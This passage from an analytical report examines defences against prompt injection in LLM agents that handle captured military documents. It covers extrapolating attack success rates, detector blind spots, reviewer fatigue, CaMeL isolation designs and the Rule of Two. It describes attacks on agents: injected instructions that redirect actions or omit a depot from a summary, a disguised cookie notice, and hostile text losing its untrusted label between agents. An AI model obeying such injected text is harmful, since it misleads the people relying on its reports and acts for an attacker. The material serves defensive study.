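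The extrapolation assumes that −ln p, where p is the worst prompt's chance of working on a single try, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases would bring it down to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should work about 2 percent of the time. A test that ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have found no successes.

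Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time, but this fell to 72 percent over a wider range of test sizes. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous errors in a safety test because they make a model look safer than it is. Their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

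Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a rough estimate of a rare risk is more useful than a count of zero. Applied to the browser test, the method could distinguish an agent that was never close to obeying from one that could have obeyed but happened not to in 1,100 attempts. This would take more work than the original experiments, which mostly measured the probability of a fixed answer. A hijacked agent usually acts after many steps, so testers would have to run each attack hundreds of times to see how often it works.

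The forecasts still assume that the tested prompts and future ones come from the same population and that attackers don't adapt, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Their method can extrapolate from a test of 1,000 attacks to 100,000 of the same kind, but no extrapolation from Trajectory Labs' attacks would have predicted Rehberger's.

They also suggest using the method for monitoring, which would suit captured documents. A headquarters that finds injected instructions could run each one a few hundred times on an isolated copy of its agent. If the highest success rates rose from month to month, the headquarters would have a warning before the first hijack, based on this enemy's own instructions rather than attacks a testing company imagined.

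### Assurance by design

NASA researchers responded to the limits of testing by changing how they designed systems. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) used only techniques that they could describe completely in mathematics, giving up more powerful and flexible ones that engineers can assess only by simulation and testing. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proofs are practical only if engineers design the system for them from the start and limit the number of interacting parts.

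A language model is an extremely flexible component, and nobody can currently prove how it will respond to every document. Engineers can still prove things about the simpler software and hardware around it. For example, if the agent's computer has no route to the outside, it can't send a file out, however an attacker words the request. This proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a test can't do no matter how many attacks fail.

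A barrier's protection depends on someone building it correctly. A September release of Claude Code fixed a fault that let an agent get around the list of blocked websites by adding a dot to the end of an address. Programmers can find and permanently repair a fault like that because the rule the software was supposed to enforce is exact.

Many of a military user's requirements for an agent cannot be written as exact rules. An engineer can state mathematically that no data may leave a network and check the design against that rule, but nobody can do the same for the requirement that a summary include every important depot. The defender still has to rely on testing for that kind of failure.

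## Safeguards that change the calculation

The harm a persistent attacker can expect to do depends on the success rate per attempt (p), the number of attempts, the number of successes an attack needs, and the harm each success does. Better models and detectors lower p, but nobody can be sure how low it is against a future attacker. A defender can limit attempts, raise the number of successes needed, and reduce the harm from each success without knowing p.

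### Adding filters to lower p

Suppose incoming documents pass through two filters, and each stops 99 percent of injected instructions. If the filters fail independently, one injection in 10,000 gets past both, and an attacker needs 6,932 attempts for an even chance of getting one through.

Now suppose a tenth of the injections that pass the first filter also pass the second because the two share a blind spot, perhaps for instructions written like a routine supply note. The second filter still stops 99 percent of the rest. The share that gets past both is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one in 900, and the attacker needs only 636 attempts. A third filter with the same blind spot would hardly help, because one injection in 1,000 would get past any number of such filters.

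Detectors built on similar models tend to share blind spots. Their developers train them on much of the same public text and the same published collections of attacks, so a kind of attack missing from those collections is new to all of them. If an agent mistakes an injected paragraph for a message from its user, a detector built on a related model may make the same mistake. The detector also reads the hostile text, so an attacker can include instructions for both. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in a passage that Willison quotes, object that separate models "double the attack surface".

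Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap, but it doesn't help much if the attack is a good forgery. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tested this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that an agent trying to dismiss it would open the attacker's site. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the page's code and GPT-5 checked the screenshot. The checkers had trouble catching the fake notices without also rejecting harmless pages.

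A detector can still stop attacks when it runs on the same model as the agent. Aljumaily and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, with markers around untrusted text, and none of 156 attacks succeeded, compared with 86 percent without defences. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B in both roles, 10 percent succeeded. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't cover an attacker who tunes injections against the detector. Dependence between layers can also help the defender, as it did in the email contest. It is safest to run the same attacks through all the layers together and count how many succeed, instead of multiplying the layers' separate failure rates.

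### Giving the attacker fewer attempts

The risk is at most np, so reducing the number of injected instructions an agent reads to a tenth also reduces this limit to a tenth, whatever p is. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of guidelines for developers, gives the example of an email agent that reads only messages from trusted senders. For a programming agent with access to live systems, it suggests filtering everything the agent reads by author and having people check for items the filter wrongly blocked.

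A list of trusted senders would suit a supply office's inbox, but it is no use for captured documents, because the enemy wrote all of them. An intelligence unit could instead have its agent read fewer documents. Suppose 10,000 captured files include 50 with injections, each with a 1 percent chance of success. Reading a random tenth of the files cuts the chance of a hijack from 39 to 5 percent, but leaves 9,000 files unread. Restricting sources works well only if the defender can tell which ones are more likely to be hostile than useful. A flash drive left in the middle of a desk in an abandoned building might fit that description, while a phone taken from someone who didn't expect capture probably doesn't.

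The agent can also read everything if it has no dangerous tools while it reads. Meta describes an agent that starts out searching the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the hostile text stays in the agent's context and could take effect later. A headquarters could do the same by having one session read the captured papers and a fresh session send the messages. The first session can then pass on only data that can't carry an instruction, such as map coordinates, so the second session doesn't receive most of what the papers said.

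Pausing after an alert also limits attempts. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 captured pages a day, 20 of them with injections, and a detector flags half of the injections that fail. If p is 1 percent, an agent that reads all 1,000 pages has an 18 percent chance of being hijacked. Stopping at the first alert lowers the chance to 2 percent, but the agent would then read fewer than 100 pages on average, and the rest would wait until somebody had dealt with the alert. An enemy who learned of this policy could halt the reading every morning with a crude injection meant only to trigger an alert. Setting aside only the flagged source, such as one flash drive, and continuing with the others would delay far fewer pages.

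### Requiring more than one success

If a person has to approve an agent's action, the attacker has to get past the model and then the person. With p at 1 percent and a reviewer who approves 5 percent of bad requests, an attempt succeeds 0.05 percent of the time. The attacker needs 1,386 attempts for even odds, compared with 69 without the reviewer.

That calculation covers only one request from a hijacked agent. The agent could ask again in different words, and each repetition gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Repetition may also wear the reviewer down. In a simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that every earlier request makes the reviewer 7 percent less likely to catch the next one. They chose this figure rather than measuring it in real people. The table applies it to the reviewer who starts out approving 5 percent of bad requests.

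| Requests from a hijacked agent | Steady reviewer approves at least one | Tiring reviewer approves at least one | Tiring reviewer's error rate on the last request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 31% | 18% |
| 5 | 23% | 63% | 29% |
| 10 | 40% | 98% | 51% |

If each hijacked agent can ask for approval ten times, the attacker needs 173 injection attempts for a 50% chance of success against the steady reviewer, but only 71 against the one who tires. That is barely more than with no reviewer.

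Harmless requests also tire reviewers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can disguise a harmful command as an innocuous one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.9 percent of the time and may never learn about the mistake.

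Limiting approval requests helps a lot. In one simulation, human approval was the only safeguard and the agent always obeyed the attacker. Without a limit, the agent got a severe action approved in every episode. That fell to 37 percent of episodes when the software refused everything after two requests, and to 17 percent when it refused everything after one. The one-request limit also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5 to 95.4 percent, since some of them need more than one approval.

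A two-person rule has the same weakness as two filters. If two reviewers each independently approve 5 percent of bad requests, 0.25 percent get past both. But if the second reviewer signs without looking half the time because a colleague has already signed, 2.6 percent get past both, so the second signature only roughly halves the error rate. Two reviewers who read only the agent's summary and not the original document are even less independent, because one false summary misleads them both.

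Confirmation from a source the attacker doesn't control is a stronger safeguard. If a hijacked summary reports that a road is free of mines, a drone may show fresh digging. The attacker would then also have to falsify what the drone shows. These checks take time and drone flights, so they make sense only for important decisions.

### Limits outside the model

Unlike a detector or a reviewer, ordinary software that enforces a rule can't be fooled by clever wording, because it doesn't interpret the text. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. The contractor's agent on the Pentagon network had an administrator's login, so the login provided little protection.

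Aljumaily and colleagues tested a separate program that permits only the actions the user's task needs and also tracks confidential data. Qwen2.5-7B, serving as the agent, proposed the attacker's action in 84 percent of attacks, but the attacker achieved the goal in only 8 percent. The agent still completed 99 percent of its ordinary tasks, the same as without the program. For any action the program always blocks, p is zero.

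Much of the protection depends on how carefully someone writes the program. A simple list of permitted tools would have let through 27 of 33 harmful variants of tool calls. Basic checks on the details of each call would have let through 18, more careful checks 6, and the strictest checks 1.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by never showing untrusted text to the model that decides what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts in detail. Suppose an officer asks an agent to list the depots mentioned in some captured papers and email the list to Major Hill:

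1. A planning model reads the officer's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the papers. It writes a short program that opens the papers, extracts the depots and emails the list to Major Hill.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the contents of the papers where the planning model can't see them.
3. To extract the depots, the interpreter calls another model, which reads the papers but has no tools. This "quarantined" model can only return an answer, in this case a list.
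4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything it computes from the papers inherits their label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, it could refuse to send the list to an address that came from the captured papers. According to TechSpot, it can also ask the user to confirm.

If one of the papers contains an instruction to forward everything to an outside address, the quarantined model may well try to follow it. But the model has no way to send anything, and the program has no step for forwarding files.

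The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks when the next step depends on what they find. CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents with tools, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss when one agent handed out work to others. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports on an easier case, in which the plan never depended on what the page contained. A simplified version of CaMeL stopped all 210 attacks on a small model and still produced a usable summary for nine pages out of ten.

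In a separate security test, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. The attacks were not very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of them without CaMeL. The attacks that still succeeded all worked the same way. A coordinating agent copied text from an untrusted source into its message to another agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a user's request. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but the hostile text lost its "untrusted" label when it passed between them. In one demonstration, an attack of this kind made an agent email job applicants' details to an outsider as well as posting them to the right colleague.

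The revised version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. No attack succeeded against it on any of the five models, and it lowered the success rate on professional tasks by only another 3.2 points on average.

The loss is worse for agents that work by looking at a screen, because the planning model has to anticipate every window that might appear. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents and gave it 109 tasks that an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed. The isolated version completed 31 of them on the first try and 62 within five tries. Screen-based work was also where injections succeeded most often against Claude Fable 5.1, so agents lose the most capability in the setting where they most need protection. The fake cookie notice still worked, because the plan already had a step for clicking on cookie notices.

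Other work from 2026 adds proofs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that changes to data labelled untrusted can't influence any value that the system treats as trusted. CaMeLoT, which researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment helped to write, checks the planning model's program before any of it runs. For example, if a policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, a verification tool looks for any path through the program that skips the approval. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The tool can prove that the agent will always ask for approval, but it can't prove that the person who gives approval will read the request.

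### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is an example of a broader approach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build agents on this principle:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of commands and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
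| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the contents of an email that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text without tools | Change what the reading model returns |
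| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, such as a database search |

They applied these patterns to ten kinds of agent and assessed the results by reasoning, without measuring attack success rates. Some agents would lose much more usefulness than others. An email assistant that plans in advance would lose little, because it shouldn't be taking instructions from incoming mail anyway. A file assistant limited to a fixed list of commands would be immune to injections in the files but would lose most of its ability to search by meaning. For a programming agent, the safest design shows it only a strictly formatted description of other people's code, with no examples or explanations.

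Meta's rule is simpler. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted material.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have a person supervising it, or some other reliable check. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, thought this was the best practical advice available while detectors remained unreliable. In a later forum post as simonw, he objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do damage even without access to private data. Such an agent could, for example, delete the only copy of a public record. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions and has not published a measured success rate for it.

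An agent that reads captured papers and writes to a secret intelligence database has all three properties, so it would need supervision. One that only summarises the papers on a closed network has two, which satisfies the rule, but a prompt injection can still make it leave the depot out of its summary.

### Corrupted advice

Limits on an agent's actions don't stop an injection that only changes what the agent tells people. Suppose one of the captured papers contains an instruction for any software reading it to omit the northern depot. CaMeL's quarantined model follows it and returns a list without that depot. The interpreter labels the list as coming from captured papers, but an accurate list would have the same label. The program then emails the list to Major Hill, as the officer asked, without breaking any rule. The staff choose targets from a map that is missing the depot.

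This kind of attack also got past the strictest program in the test with Qwen2.5-7B. Eight percent of attacks succeeded, all on one of the 13 tasks, where the injection made the agent put a false statement about pressure into a status report. The agent had permission to write the report, so more checks on its tool calls wouldn't have helped. Aljumaily and colleagues scored the harm as only three out of ten because they rated each tool, not what the agent wrote with it. Meta also lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of prompt injection that its rule doesn't prevent. Treating false statements as minor is reasonable for a shopping assistant but not for a headquarters choosing targets, where a false summary may be the most valuable thing an enemy can get.

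The defender's remaining option is to make the attacker succeed more than once. The map-reduce pattern helps because an injection in one paper can't affect how the model reads the others. If three papers mention the depot, the enemy would have to doctor all three and succeed each time. This is easier than three independent successes, since the same model reads all three papers and the enemy can reuse the same wording, but it is still harder than hiding one paragraph in the second box.

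Adding a false depot is easier than hiding a real one, because a single planted paper is enough. That paper doesn't need to contain an injection, as the false letters of 1943 showed. The staff could list a depot only if two unrelated papers mention it, but they would then lose every real depot that appears in only one.

Checking a sample of the original pages catches large campaigns better than small ones. If an analyst rereads a random 5 percent of the pages and would recognise any doctored page, the chance of finding at least one is 92 percent when 50 pages are doctored, but 5 percent when only one is. An attacker who has practised in private and needs only one or two good injections would therefore usually escape notice.

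### Deciding which tasks to give to agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents can't yet be made secure but agents built for one application can. This seems right for many military office jobs. An agent that copies part numbers from suppliers' forms into a stock system needs few tools, and its developers can write down every action it should take. A wrong part number could still get through, but a storekeeper can compare it with the form, and the army can send the part back.

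Willison is less willing to accept the remaining risk. He thinks the only reliable way to prevent data theft is to remove the agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted text or its ability to send anything out. In October 2025 he wrote that the risks of browser agents still felt "insurmountably high". Browser agents have since done much better in tests, but his argument never depended on a particular success rate. It implies that no agent should work unsupervised on a job that needs all three if one mistake can't be undone.

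Supervising an agent's actions isn't enough to protect against corrupted advice. Some questions rely on text the enemy wrote, have answers nobody can check against another source, and lead to decisions nobody can reverse. One example is whether a building is empty of civilians, judged only from papers found nearby. An agent shouldn't answer that question, even if an officer signs the order afterwards. It could still translate the papers and point to the pages that mention the building, as long as an analyst reads those pages and searches the others before anyone decides.
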